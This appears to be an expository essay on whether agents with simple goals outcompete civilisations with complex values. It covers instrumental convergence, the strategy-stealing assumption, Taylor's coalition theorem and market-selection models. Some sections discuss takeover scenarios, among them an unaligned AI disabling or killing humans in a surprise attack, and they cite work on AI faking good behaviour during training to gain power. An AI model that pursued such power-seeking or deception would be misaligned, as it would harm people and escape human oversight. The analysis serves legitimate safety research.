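# Do simple goals win or lose against complex values under competition?

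## What makes a goal simple, and what it means to win

The simplicity of agents' goals may affect which agents gain resources and influence when they compete. The question arises wherever a process favors agents that act in certain ways, as in biological evolution, markets and the training of AI systems. It matters in AI safety because a common worry is about an AI system with a narrow goal competing with people who want many things at once.

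One competitor might be an artificial agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and the other a civilisation with ordinary human values. The civilisation's members want to live well, care about their children and about fairness, disagree about a good deal, and are undecided on some matters. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used the paperclip agent, along with agents that count the grains of sand on Boracay or compute digits of pi for ever, to illustrate his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. If Bostrom is right, the paperclip agent can be as good at planning, engineering and negotiation as the whole civilisation, and the outcome of their contest then depends on what they want.

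### Four meanings of "simple"

A goal can be simple in four ways. It can be short to describe. It can be easy to check, meaning that someone can reliably measure, with little effort, how far an agent has achieved it. It can be easy to optimise, meaning that good ways of achieving it are easy to find. It can also make its holder easy for others to predict. The paperclip goal looks simple in all four ways, which is probably why people switch between these meanings without noticing.

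A goal can be simple to state but hard to achieve, and an agent pursuing it can be hard to predict. The object of chess takes one line to state, and it is easy to tell from the final position whether a player has achieved it. Yet after centuries of study, and with computers that play far better than any human, nobody knows what perfect play from the opening position looks like. Anyone playing a strong chess program knows what its moves are for, but hardly anyone can guess the next one. Bostrom makes the same point about very intelligent agents, whose general need for resources we might foresee without foreseeing what they would do to get them. Conversely, people with complex values can be predictable. Nobody could write out their neighbours' values, but most of us can safely predict that the neighbours will not burn down the street for the insurance money.

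The length of a goal's description does not determine how easily someone can check whether the goal has been met. To describe the task of copying out a telephone directory, one has to supply the whole directory, because no short rule generates the names and numbers. But any patient clerk can do the job and any other clerk can check it. The goal "find the shortest program that prints this file" takes only one line to state. Anyone can run a candidate program and see that it prints the file, but mathematicians have proved that no general method can establish, for every file, which program is the shortest. It helps to reserve "simple objective" for a goal with a short, exact description, and to call a goal "checkable" when someone can score it reliably with little effort, however long its description.

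The length of that shortest program is called Kolmogorov complexity, and it is the standard measure of how short a description can get. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith warns that this measure depends on the choice of programming language. He also distinguishes it from two other meanings of simplicity. One is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that a network uses to encode something. The other is prior probability, where "simple" means only "likely before any evidence comes in". Carlsmith calls this last usage trivial, and it would make the present question circular, because defining likely goals as simple does not show that simple goals are likely to prevail.

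A program that searches through possible plans for the one that yields the most paperclips may have a very short description, but it needs a lot of computation every time it acts. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* bases its argument on this difference between description length and computation. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to improve its score, works on networks that use a fixed amount of computation, and it doesn't strongly favour short descriptions in themselves. If that is correct, it weakens one popular reason to expect AI training to favour agents that search for ways to achieve a simple objective.

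Human values are the usual example of a complex goal. *Complexity of value*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety, sets out the thesis that human values contain many independent facts that no short program could capture. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These are hard to reduce to one another. An agent that cared only about happiness might give people some freedom if this made them happier, but a powerful one would produce more happiness by manufacturing maximally happy brains without regard for freedom. The thesis also holds that a small omission can destroy most of the value. An AI given 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a good life might achieve 0% of what people wanted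 instead of 95%, for instance because the missing part was the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it.

The thesis is based more on examples than on proof, and the article concedes that a definite answer would need a settled account of what makes anything valuable. Some doubters think that after enough reflection, people would drop most of their apparent values and keep something simple, such as a version of utilitarianism. They may be right, but a civilisation that does not yet know whether its values are simple cannot act on the simple version. For the purposes of competition, its values are therefore complex, meaning that they have many parts that trade off against each other and that it cannot fully state them.

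Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to discard any part of its goals that takes more memory and processing than its chance of ever mattering can justify. Carlsmith's rough arithmetic suggests that this reason is very weak. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. Even this overstates what a simpler agent would save, because a paperclip agent that deals with people also needs the concept of honesty, if only to work out when they are lying. The only extra storage needed is for directing the agent's motivation at one concept it already has rather than another. With 2<sup>50</sup> concepts to choose from (about 10<sup>15</sup>), an average label needs at most 50 bits, which at one parameter per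 bit is one twenty-billionth of the network.

These are guesses, and Carlsmith distrusts the picture of a mind as a database of labelled concepts. But they would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude before description length alone could decide a contest. If complex values do handicap the civilisation, the more likely cause is the other properties, such as the difficulty of checking whether anyone has achieved them. Bostrom also thought it easier to build an AI with a goal like computing pi than one with human-like values. That affects how many paperclip agents enter the competition, but it doesn't settle how well they do in it.

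### Different goals, same means

The paperclip agent needs metal, energy and computing power. The civilisation needs most of the same things for its houses, hospitals and concert halls, and both must survive to achieve much. Bostrom generalised this observation in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. He discusses five: survival, the preservation of one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a goal that sounds modest may lead an agent to pursue these. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then keep using resources to recount them and check the count, as long as another check has some tiny benefit and sacrifices nothing the agent cares about.

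Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that power is useful for many goals with the claim that many agents actually pursue it. He writes that money would help him with plenty of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument he criticizes, that AI systems will seize power from humanity, requires the still stronger claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

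The bank example also matters for the contest between simple and complex values, though Thorstad does not discuss this. The agent with many values leaves the money alone, while the paperclip agent has no reason to hold back except the risk of getting caught. So the gap between what is useful to an agent and what it pursues is one way complex values could slow their holder down. How much they do so depends on how many profitable opportunities resemble robbing a bank. Quite a few don't, such as building a better factory, which hardly anyone would object to on moral grounds. A reputation for robbery is also a disadvantage in itself.

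The thesis may also predict less than it appears to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises it in decision theory and finds at least some truth in it. But he concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it without substantive information about what the agent ultimately wants. He thinks the thesis is more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom is likewise most confident about a superintelligence without serious rivals. He wrote that for agents facing others of similar strength, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understood. The paperclip agent and the civilisation are in that situation. It seems safe to assume that both will want resources, but we need a separate argument to show that they will want them equally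 or go equally far to get them.

### Shares, growth gaps and one-off costs

Winning here means holding the larger share of resources in the long run. Resources include energy, matter, money, computing power and anything else an agent can use to pursue its goals. This narrow standard doesn't measure whether the winner does anything worthwhile, and it can differ from success by an agent's own standards. A civilisation that spends half its income on hospitals and concerts, for example, gets much of what it wants but may still lose share to a rival that reinvests everything.

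Selection is any process in which some agents, firms or trained behaviours gain share because of how they act. Among replicators, such as organisms or machines that copy themselves, those that leave the most surviving copies spread. Firms use profits to expand and go bankrupt if they keep losing money. In AI training, developers score what a model does, and gradient descent strengthens the internal workings that led to high scores. These processes reward different things, so a goal can do well under one and badly under another. For example, a goal that nobody can score has a disadvantage in training that it would not have among replicators, because their spread doesn't depend on scores.

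For replicators and firms, a short formula connects growth to shares. Let the two competitors hold resources $R_1$ and $R_2$, and let these grow continuously at constant rates $g_1$ and $g_2$. Then the ratio between them after $t$ years is

$$\frac{R_1(t)}{R_2(t)} = \frac{R_1(0)}{R_2(0)} \cdot e^{(g_1 - g_2)t}$$

Only the difference between the two growth rates affects the ratio. A lasting difference is called a growth gap. Suppose the paperclip agent and the civilisation start level, and the paperclip agent grows one percentage point a year faster. After 100 years the ratio is $e^1$, or about 2.7:1. After 500 years it is $e^5$, or about 148:1. The civilisation has then lost, even if it is far richer than when it began, because it holds less than 1% of the total.

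A one-off loss does not compound. Suppose the civilisation loses 10% of its resources at the outset, perhaps because it stopped to argue about what it wanted, and then grows as fast as its rival. The ratio of their resources stays at 0.9:1 permanently. If the civilisation instead grew one percentage point a year faster than its rival, it would make up that loss in under eleven years, and a loss of half its resources in about 69. So whether a supposed advantage of simple goals compounds usually matters more than how large it is today.

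The smallest advantages add up to little even when they compound. Carlsmith's figure for the burden of representing honesty is a millionth of a network's capacity. If we generously assume that this burden permanently lowers a 5% annual growth rate by a millionth of its value, a 1:1 ratio would take about 20 million years to become 2.7:1.

The formula assumes that each competitor grows in proportion to what it already has, at a steady rate, and that neither attacks the other or trades with it. The first assumption fails over very long periods. Bostrom notes that the speed of light limits an expanding agent to polynomial growth (its territory grows like a power of the elapsed time, which is much slower than an exponential), and that the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually puts the remaining matter out of reach. A small edge stops compounding under polynomial growth. If two agents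 spread through empty space in all directions without getting in each other's way, and one moves 1% faster, it ends up with about 3% more volume however long they go on. In AI training, what grows is a model's tendency to behave one way rather than another, and the formula is at best an analogy there.

People hold three views on whether simple goals beat complex values under competition. Some think simple goals win because they are easier to optimise, which lets their holders grow faster. Others think the content of a goal makes no difference, because a competitor with any values can copy the best methods of gaining resources and decide later how to use them. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption. A third view is that simple goals lose, either because single-minded agents are brittle where an agent with many drives might adapt, or because others distrust them and refuse to deal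 with them.

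## Why the need for resources may make goals irrelevant

The paperclip agent and the civilisation need many of the same resources. If each gathers them before turning to its final goal, their goals may make no difference to who gathers more. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, competing with a paperclip maximiser. Both act the same way, including in any fighting and bargaining, until the end, when the utilitarian builds happy minds and the paperclip maximiser builds paperclips.

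In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes an unaligned AI, meaning one with goals that people did not intend it to have, that controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control the other 99%. Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and each group copies the AI's strategy for gaining influence. All 100 competitors then have equal resources and the same strategy, so there is no reason to expect any of them to end up with more than the others. Each can expect 1% of the resources in the long run, and the humans together can expect 99%.

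This only works if the humans can do what the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. The name comes from an argument in game theory that the second player in certain games cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could use it too.

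If the strategy-stealing assumption is true, agents with complex values can grow their resources as fast as agents with simple objectives, and losing resources to a rival is a one-time setback. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates this with hedge funds. The owner of a $1 million fund gives $100,000 to a rival by mistake. If the owner can split the remaining $900,000 into nine funds that invest just as the rival does, they can expect to keep 90% of the combined money. If they can't, and the rival's money keeps growing faster than theirs, the mistake may eventually cost them nearly everything.

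Even if no rival grows faster, a civilisation can lose by repeating the same mistake. If it hands over 1% of what it has left every year, it holds only 37% of the total after a century. Christiano similarly worries that people will keep giving resources to unaligned AI systems because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Taylor's theorem and its conditions

Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it for an idealised game in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. There are $n$ players, and player $i$ chooses an action $a_i$. The outcome may also depend on an unknown fact about the world, $X$, such as whether fusion or sunlight will turn out to be the better source of energy. Each player then receives a share $s_i$ of the total. Shares cannot be negative, and they add up to 1:

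$$s_i(X, a_1, \dots, a_n) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(X, a_1, \dots, a_n) = 1$$

The game must also be symmetric, which means that if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares and nobody else's share would change. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

Taylor showed that if a coalition contains at least $(k-1)/k$ of the players, for some whole number $k$, and knows how everyone else will choose, it can secure an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$. For example, a coalition of 99% of the players can secure an expected share of at least 99%. The proof treats everyone outside the coalition as a single opponent with $m$ players. The coalition forms at least $k-1$ groups of $m$ players each, and any members left over can do as they like. Each group picks its actions by the same random procedure as the opponent, but independently.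 Because the game treats all players alike, the opponent and these groups have equal expected shares. There are at least $k$ such shares, so the opponent can expect at most $1/k$, and the coalition gets the rest.

The result holds whatever $X$ is. The coalition doesn't need good judgement about fusion and sunlight, because its groups make the same bets as the opponent. It doesn't need better coordination than the opponent either, because Taylor's proof only requires players to coordinate within their own small group. That matters because, as she noted, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which would make it hard for a large coalition to keep a common secret.

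Because the total is fixed, a limit on the opponent's share guarantees the coalition a minimum share. Christiano thinks the real long-run contest is roughly like this, because what anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet influence. Colonising space sooner would bring more of them within reach, but he expects present decisions to shift the date by decades, which is very little compared with astronomical changes that take billions of years.

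The total amount of resources is not fixed if someone can destroy some of them. Two sides in an arms race, for example, may both end up poorer without either losing share to the other. Carlsmith distinguishes such losses from failures of strategy-stealing. Both sides in an arms race would prefer to avoid the waste, so they have a reason to reach an agreement, whereas a competitor with a real advantage has no reason to give it up.

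Symmetry means that the same resources and actions do as much for one player as for another. It would fail if a law let only humans own land, which would favour humans, or if a plague killed only humans, which would favour the AI.

The argument also holds only if the humans are the majority. A majority with 99% of the resources can split into 99 groups that each copy an agent with 1%, but that agent cannot copy a strategy that requires 99%. Christiano's example of such a strategy is working preferentially with people who share one's values, which works better the more of them there are. Taylor proved that a minority has no comparable guarantee. Suppose 100 players are in a game that divides everything among those who name the most popular number, and 51 of them secretly agree on a random number between 1 and 1,000. The other 49 can only guess it, so together they can expect less than a thousandth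 of the total.

A majority can also get less than its proportional share. In one game, five players each choose red or blue, and the smaller camp wins the whole pot. Two of them form an alliance and choose different colours. The other three get nothing if they all choose the same colour. If they split two and one, they get half the pot, although they are 60% of the players. Taylor's theorem also guarantees them only half, because the third player is left over after the copying, with no fourth to form another pair. With 99 groups against one, a few leftover players would hardly matter.

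Taylor's coalition must know how its opponent chooses actions, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Rivals hide their plans, and a plan that suits one agent's circumstances may be useless in another's. For example, a mining company in Norway cannot dig at the same site as one in Chile. Taylor suggested treating an action as a method for turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gaining resources, but she did not find it obvious how to infer that method from another agent's behaviour.

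Christiano answers that the humans can use whatever procedure the AI used to find its strategy, rather than watching the AI and imitating it. In practice, this means having an AI of their own that is just as capable and knows just as much about gaining influence, but works for them. He therefore considers a failure to align AI with human intentions the most important way the assumption could be false.

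### Gathering first and deciding later

Unlike Carlsmith's utilitarian, the civilisation doesn't know what it ultimately wants to build, so it can't ask an AI to plan backwards from that goal. But it can ask for things that would be useful for nearly any goal, such as money, energy, computers and secure control over them. This is why Christiano states the assumption in terms of flexible influence. In the easiest cases, the civilisation's AI can copy the utilitarian's strategy exactly, and the only difference is who gets the money.

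Knowing its goal from the start helps an agent use the resources it has, but by itself does little to help it get more. The paperclip agent can build machines that are good only for bending wire, while the civilisation has to keep its resources in a form that would do for either hospitals or concert halls. But wire-bending machines don't help anyone gain a larger share. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that an agent that turns its 10% of the world's resources into paperclips deprives everyone else of that 10% without gaining any more power to take the rest.

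In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai doubted that people can leave the gathering of resources to an AI in this way. An AI that follows its user's present wishes also follows the mistaken ones, while an unaligned AI plans directly for the long run. The user may not realise that some resource is valuable, especially one like a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop.

Christiano replied that the user's wish can be as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". A user who understands that rivals are gathering more useful things will want the AI to gather them too. Dai answered that someone playing chess against a superhuman program may know that it is taking up better positions. They still can't stop it unless they hand over every move to a program of their own that plays directly to win.

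People can let an AI choose every move in chess because everybody agrees on what counts as winning. But to let an AI seek flexible influence for them, they would have to trust it to recognise what will later be useful for values they can't yet state. Christiano's position requires an AI that people can trust with every choice about means while they keep the choice of ends. Dai doubts whether anyone can separate means from ends well enough to keep up with a rival that doesn't need to.

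### An AI that serves different goals equally well

Even an AI that tries to do whatever people ask may be better at some requests than others. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, considers a world where holders of many different goals each have a share of the resources and all get access to the same AI. He calls the AI's way of optimising value-neutral if the shares then stay the same. If holders of some goals gain a larger share, the AI has shifted the balance between goals even though it obeyed everyone.

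His first proposed measure calculates how much better each goal fares when the AI pursues it than when the AI does nothing. The standard deviation of these gains measures how far the AI departs from neutrality. A commenter objected that every competent AI would look biased against perpetual motion, because no AI can increase the number of perpetual motion machines, but many could increase the number of paperclips.

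In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), Hubinger instead compared how hard an AI optimises for each goal. Rank all possible courses of action by how well they serve a goal $U$, giving simpler ones more weight. If the AI does as well as a random pick from the best fraction $q$ of them, its optimisation power for that goal is

$$\text{opt}_U = -\log_2 q$$

An AI that finds a course of action in the top half of the possible ones has one bit of optimisation power, and each further bit halves the fraction again. This makes hard and easy goals comparable, because the measure depends only on how the chosen course of action ranks among the possible ones. Hubinger needs an extra condition to rule out goals such as making perpetual motion machines, for which every course of action ties because none can produce any. He then considers a training procedure that takes a goal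 and produces an AI to pursue it. He calls the procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if the optimisation power of the resulting AIs varies little across the goals that people might want to give them.

Suppose a procedure achieves 20 bits for making money and 5 bits for leaving the world in a good state. The AI's plan would then rank in about the top millionth of possible plans for making money, but only in the top 1/32 for the state of the world. Hubinger imagines Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, with such an AI, which sincerely tries to do what he tells it. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and other people to be happy. He might give the AI a lot of power to earn money without realising that his other values will lose out. Or he might realise this and do it anyway because Google's competitors use similar systems.

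The competition in this story is among the things one man cares about, not between him and a hostile paperclip agent, and the things that are easy to measure win. Hubinger believes that current training procedures favour goals that are easy to measure. A commenter on his earlier post asked why people couldn't tell the AI to pursue the goals it understands less aggressively until it has worked out the others. They could, but a company that did so would have to accept lower profits in the meantime, and its competitors might not do the same.

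Hubinger acknowledges that he had been mixing up two questions: whether your AI can match the strategies of other agents, and whether copies of a single AI, put to work for different values, would give some of those values an advantage. He expects the answers to agree in practice, because developers will find it easier to copy an existing AI than to design a new one, so most early systems will share strengths and weaknesses. In that case, 99 groups of humans with 99 copies of the same AI would still be at a disadvantage if that AI served their rival's goal better than theirs.

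### What a majority cannot copy

Suppose the AI with 1% of the resources could disable everyone else in a single surprise attack. In principle, the humans could have used the same strategy first, but they would have had to know that the AI existed and where to find it. Once disabled, they could not copy the attack. If attacking takes far fewer resources than defending, the initial division of resources is a poor predictor of who will win.

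However, Christiano points out that instead of copying a minority's harmful action, a majority can stop it. A civilisation with 99% of the resources can inspect the minority's data centres and confiscate its weapons, and the minority can't do the same in return. Which of these effects matters more depends on technology and on how well the minority hides.

A small group can also let others pay for things that benefit everyone. Suppose an asteroid threatens all competitors, and united humans hold 99% of the resources while an AI holds 1%. The humans receive 99% of the benefit of deflecting the asteroid, so they will probably pay. The AI receives the remaining 1% without paying and can invest what it saved. The humans can't copy this, because if they stop paying, nobody deflects the asteroid. Splitting into 99 independent groups would make matters worse, since each group would then be tempted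 to let the others pay. But neither free-riding nor a surprise attack requires a simple goal, since a small sect with complicated beliefs could do both.

Some strategies also gain nothing that a competitor with other values could use. In Christiano's example, a clever manoeuvre under a parliament's obscure rules gives one set of values an advantage without earning any money that could have gone to someone else. He suggests that people who disliked the result might set up a different parliament, but he is unsure whether that is enough.

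Killing all humans is a more extreme case, because it could increase an AI's power but never humanity's. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* suggests that people might instead use whatever ingenuity could devise such a plan for their own purposes. That would help, but equal ingenuity doesn't guarantee an equal result, because a plan for protecting eight billion people may require far more resources than a plan for killing them.

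A reader of Christiano's essay questioned the starting point, asking how humans would come to hold 99% of the resources alongside an unaligned AI with 1%. A commenter on Hubinger's earlier post similarly argued that if nobody knows how to align AI, the humans have no AI of their own to match the rival's. If somebody does know, people will presumably not release unaligned systems, apart from a few released by mistake or built on purpose by malicious people. The commenter thought this was not the main scenario to worry about.

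If unaligned AIs held 99% of the resources instead, they could likewise divide into 99 groups and copy whatever the humans did, and by Taylor's theorem they would keep their share. So even if the strategy-stealing assumption is true, complex values only keep the share they start with, and a civilisation that starts with 1% can expect to stay small at best.

### Christiano's eleven failures, sorted

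Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is a good enough approximation that people can act as if it were and then study the exceptions. At least one reader of his essay found the exceptions more convincing than the conclusion, and judged the assumption mostly false. He lists eleven ways in which it could fail, and they fall into groups according to the property that gives one side its advantage:

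- When a goal is easy to check, people may find it easier to build AI systems that pursue it (the extra cost of pursuing the intended values instead is the alignment tax), and easier to build effective institutions around it.
- When a goal is easy to state or argue for, its holders may coordinate better, and they may win more converts.
- When values depend on living people, a rival can threaten those people or manipulate what they want, and each new generation may want something different from the last.
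- When an agent minds destruction less than others do, it can make threats in bargaining that they can't, and it can take risks that they won't.
- When people want things other than long-run influence, they spend resources on those things now.
- If civilisations like ours also exist inside computer simulations, influence may work in strange ways that favour no particular kind of goal.

The paperclip agent benefits from the first two groups because its goal is easy to check and to state. It also avoids the third because it doesn't have to protect anyone to preserve its goal. Christiano notes that "do what this human wants" is a simple description only if you have the human at hand, so people with complex values need protection as long as nobody can write those values down. A simple goal doesn't necessarily make an agent more willing to destroy things. A paperclip maximiser would lose a lot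 if the world's metal became unusable, and some people with complex values are reckless.

Agents with complex values need not spend on the present either, though humans usually do. If the AI devotes everything to influencing the future and humans devote only a tenth, Christiano would not be surprised to see the AI's 1% share grow to about 10% of the influence. He treats this as a one-time advantage because humanity's long-run preferences can still be pursued as efficiently as the AI's goal. But if humans consume nine-tenths of their income every year while the AI reinvests all of its own, the AI's resources will keep growing faster than theirs.

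## What markets select for: patience, accurate beliefs and attitude to risk

Economists have studied who gains and loses wealth under competition since the 1950s, mostly among investors and firms. According to the market selection hypothesis, competition eliminates people and firms that make bad decisions, until the survivors behave as if they were perfectly rational. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) traces the idea to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian wrote in 1950 that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear. Friedman argued in 1953 that a business will prosper and expand if it acts consistently with maximising its returns, even by accident. He concluded that economists can treat firms as profit maximisers, whatever their managers are thinking.

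Taken at face value, this argument implies that complex values lose under competition. An owner who also cares about the staff, the town and the quality of the work will sometimes turn down a profit, and should then lose to an owner who never does. But Alchian was more cautious than Friedman, because he thought a firm only had to do better than its rivals to survive. Dutta and Radner note that although the argument was popular, few economists had analysed it rigorously. Those who did found that a trader's survival can depend on how patient the trader is and how well the trader predicts events, but not on what the trader wants to buy.

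### Betting on a coin for 500 rounds

In *The Market Organism* (2006), the economists Blume and Easley work through a small example that builds on their earlier results and on a proof by Alvaro Sandroni. In a version with a coin, traders can buy two assets before each toss. One pays a dollar on heads, and the other pays a dollar on tails. This makes the market complete, meaning traders can bet on, or insure against, anything that might happen.

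Each trader has a discount factor $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 values consumption in the next period 99% as much as the same consumption now. The traders have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of their consumption is worth the same to them. Each trader consumes a fraction $1-\beta$ of their wealth every period and invests the rest according to their beliefs. If they think heads has a probability of 60%, they put 60% of the investment into the heads asset and 40% into the tails asset.

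All traders pay the same prices, so prices cancel out when we compare two of them. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities they gave to the side that actually came up, their wealth ratio changes in one period as follows:

$$\frac{w_1(t+1)}{w_2(t+1)} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} \cdot \frac{p_1}{p_2} \cdot \frac{w_1(t)}{w_2(t)}$$

Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and have the same beliefs, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98. The less patient trader consumes 2% of their wealth each period instead of 1%. After 500 periods, the more patient trader is about 160 times as wealthy.

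Now suppose they are equally patient, but one knows that the coin is fair and the other thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. Relative to the first trader, the second gains 20% on every head and loses 20% on every tail. One head and one tail together leave the mistaken trader with 96% of their former relative wealth. The average loss per period, in the natural logarithm of wealth, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.020$$

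This is twice the 0.010 that the impatient trader lost per period, and after 500 periods it typically produces a ratio of about 27,000:1. Statisticians call this measure of a belief's distance from the truth its relative entropy. Blume and Easley subtract it from the logarithm of the discount factor to get a survival index:

$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - I(p_i)$$

Here $I(p_i)$ is the relative entropy of trader $i$'s beliefs. A trader with a lower index than another trader ends up with almost no wealth. Patience can therefore make up for inaccurate beliefs. A trader with a discount factor of 0.99 who believes in the 60% coin has almost the same index as a well-informed trader with a discount factor of 0.97, and will eventually ruin a well-informed trader with a discount factor of 0.96. Market prices then come to reflect the patient trader's false belief.

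The survival index does not depend on what the traders buy. Even if the civilisation buys hospitals and concerts while the paperclip agent buys wire, the ratio of their wealth never changes as long as they are equally patient and hold the same beliefs. This result agrees with the strategy-stealing assumption, but the argument for it is different, since each trader pursues its own goals without copying the other.

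Equal indices do not keep the shares stable, though. Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, one expecting 60% heads and the other 40%. Every head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.5, and every tail divides it by 1.5. The ratio wanders without limit, and each trader repeatedly comes close to owning everything. Blume and Easley show that if more than three things can happen in each period, some traders vanish even though nobody has a higher index, because the vanishing traders' beliefs lie between those of the others. A civilisation that wants to keep its share of the resources therefore takes more risk by matching a rival's average accuracy than by sharing the rival's beliefs.

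Traders who learn from experience can also gain from having simpler beliefs, rather than simpler goals. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that, other things being equal, the market favours traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial hypotheses include the truth. Among these, it favours traders with fewer unknowns to estimate, because they learn faster. In standard statistical models, this advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of periods for each extra unknown, much more slowly than the exponential effect of patience. The paperclip agent gets no special benefit from this, because to trade well it has to predict the same coin, or the same economy, as everyone else.

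### When it matters what the wealth is for

Logarithmic utility is a special case, but Blume and Easley prove that discount factors and beliefs alone determine who survives in any economy whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Complete competitive markets produce such outcomes. In the proof, traders exchange consumption between dates and between possible events until no further exchange would benefit both sides. After these exchanges, the value an impatient trader places on one more unit of consumption rises over time relative to the value a patient trader places on it. Total consumption has an upper limit, so the patient trader's value for an extra unit never falls below some minimum. The impatient trader's value must then rise without limit, which happens only if their consumption falls towards zero.

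The shape of the utility function affects how quickly this happens, but not who vanishes. The proof assumes that more consumption is always better, that each extra unit is worth less than the last, and that the first tiny amounts are extremely valuable, so nobody willingly risks ending up with nothing. It also assumes that the total available to consume stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley say the result still holds if the total grows slowly, but may fail if it grows quickly.

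Growth matters because people who expect to be richer may want to enjoy some of that wealth in advance. How strongly they want this depends on how fast consumption loses its value for them. Let $\gamma$ measure this, so that doubling a trader's consumption divides the value of one more unit by $2^\gamma$. For logarithmic utility, $\gamma$ is 1. For an agent that values the ten-billionth paperclip nearly as much as the first, it is close to 0. If the total grows at a steady rate $g$, the exchange argument gives a new survival index:

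$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - I(p_i) - \gamma_i\, g$$

Suppose two traders are equally patient and well informed, but one has $\gamma = 1$ and the other has $\gamma = 3$. Their economy grows by 2% a year. Once the first trader holds most of the wealth, the first trader's consumption grows by 2% a year, while the second's grows by only about 0.7%. The second trader becomes richer but still loses nearly all of their share of the wealth.

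This gives an insatiable goal a compounding advantage, at least while growth lasts. Many human wants are satiable, since a third kitchen is worth little to someone who has two, whereas the paperclip agent can always use more wealth. But a goal's complexity doesn't determine whether it is satiable. A civilisation with complex values may also have a low $\gamma$ if it always finds new people to help or new worlds to settle. An agent that wants exactly one statue of its founder has a very simple goal, but it has no use for most of its wealth except to protect the statue.

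The result also changes when markets are incomplete, meaning that some assets don't exist and traders can't insure against everything or bet against every mistake. Blume and Easley show that utility functions can then affect survival, and that the market selection hypothesis fails. In their most compelling example, according to *The Market Organism*, an excessively optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate the market. The extra saving can outweigh the mistake because better-informed traders lack the assets they would need to profit from the optimism until it ruined the optimist.

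Real markets are incomplete. Nobody sells a contract that pays out if a particular political movement takes over in 2090, and people who aren't born yet can't trade. The theorem therefore describes how little goals could matter under ideal conditions. Under less ideal conditions, a goal may help its holder if it leads to more saving. Complex values could encourage saving as well as simple ones, for example if they included a strong wish to leave something to one's grandchildren.

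### A simple goal that bankrupts its holder

The simplest attitude to wealth is to value every dollar equally. An agent has this attitude if it cares only about the expected number of paperclips it gets and can always buy them at the same price. Its utility is linear in wealth, so it falls outside Blume and Easley's theorem, which assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the last.

Suppose the agent can bet at even money on a coin that lands in its favor 60% of the time. It gets back \$1.20 on average for every dollar it stakes, so it stakes everything it has in every round. After ten rounds, its expected wealth is 6.2 times its starting wealth, and no other way of betting gives a higher expectation. But all of that expected wealth comes from the case where it wins all ten rounds and ends with 1,024 times its starting wealth. The probability of that is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, and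 in every other case it goes bankrupt.

A more cautious agent stakes only a fraction $f$ of its wealth each time. The average growth in the logarithm of its wealth per round is

$$0.6 \ln(1+f) + 0.4 \ln(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f$ is 0.2, where it equals about 0.020. The 20% stake is called the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956. It makes wealth grow by about 2% a round in the long run. After six wins and four losses, the cautious agent has about 1.22 times its original wealth. The linear agent has less than that after ten rounds 99.4% of the time.

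The trader with logarithmic utility bets in the same way. If both assets cost 50 cents and the trader correctly expects heads 60% of the time, putting 60% of the investment on heads and 40% on tails has the same effect as staking 20% of it on heads. Other investors may want something different from their bets, and the bets they prefer may not be the ones that best help them survive. Dutta and Radner describe a 1992 model by Blume and Easley in which the decision rule most likely to succeed need not maximise an investor's utility.

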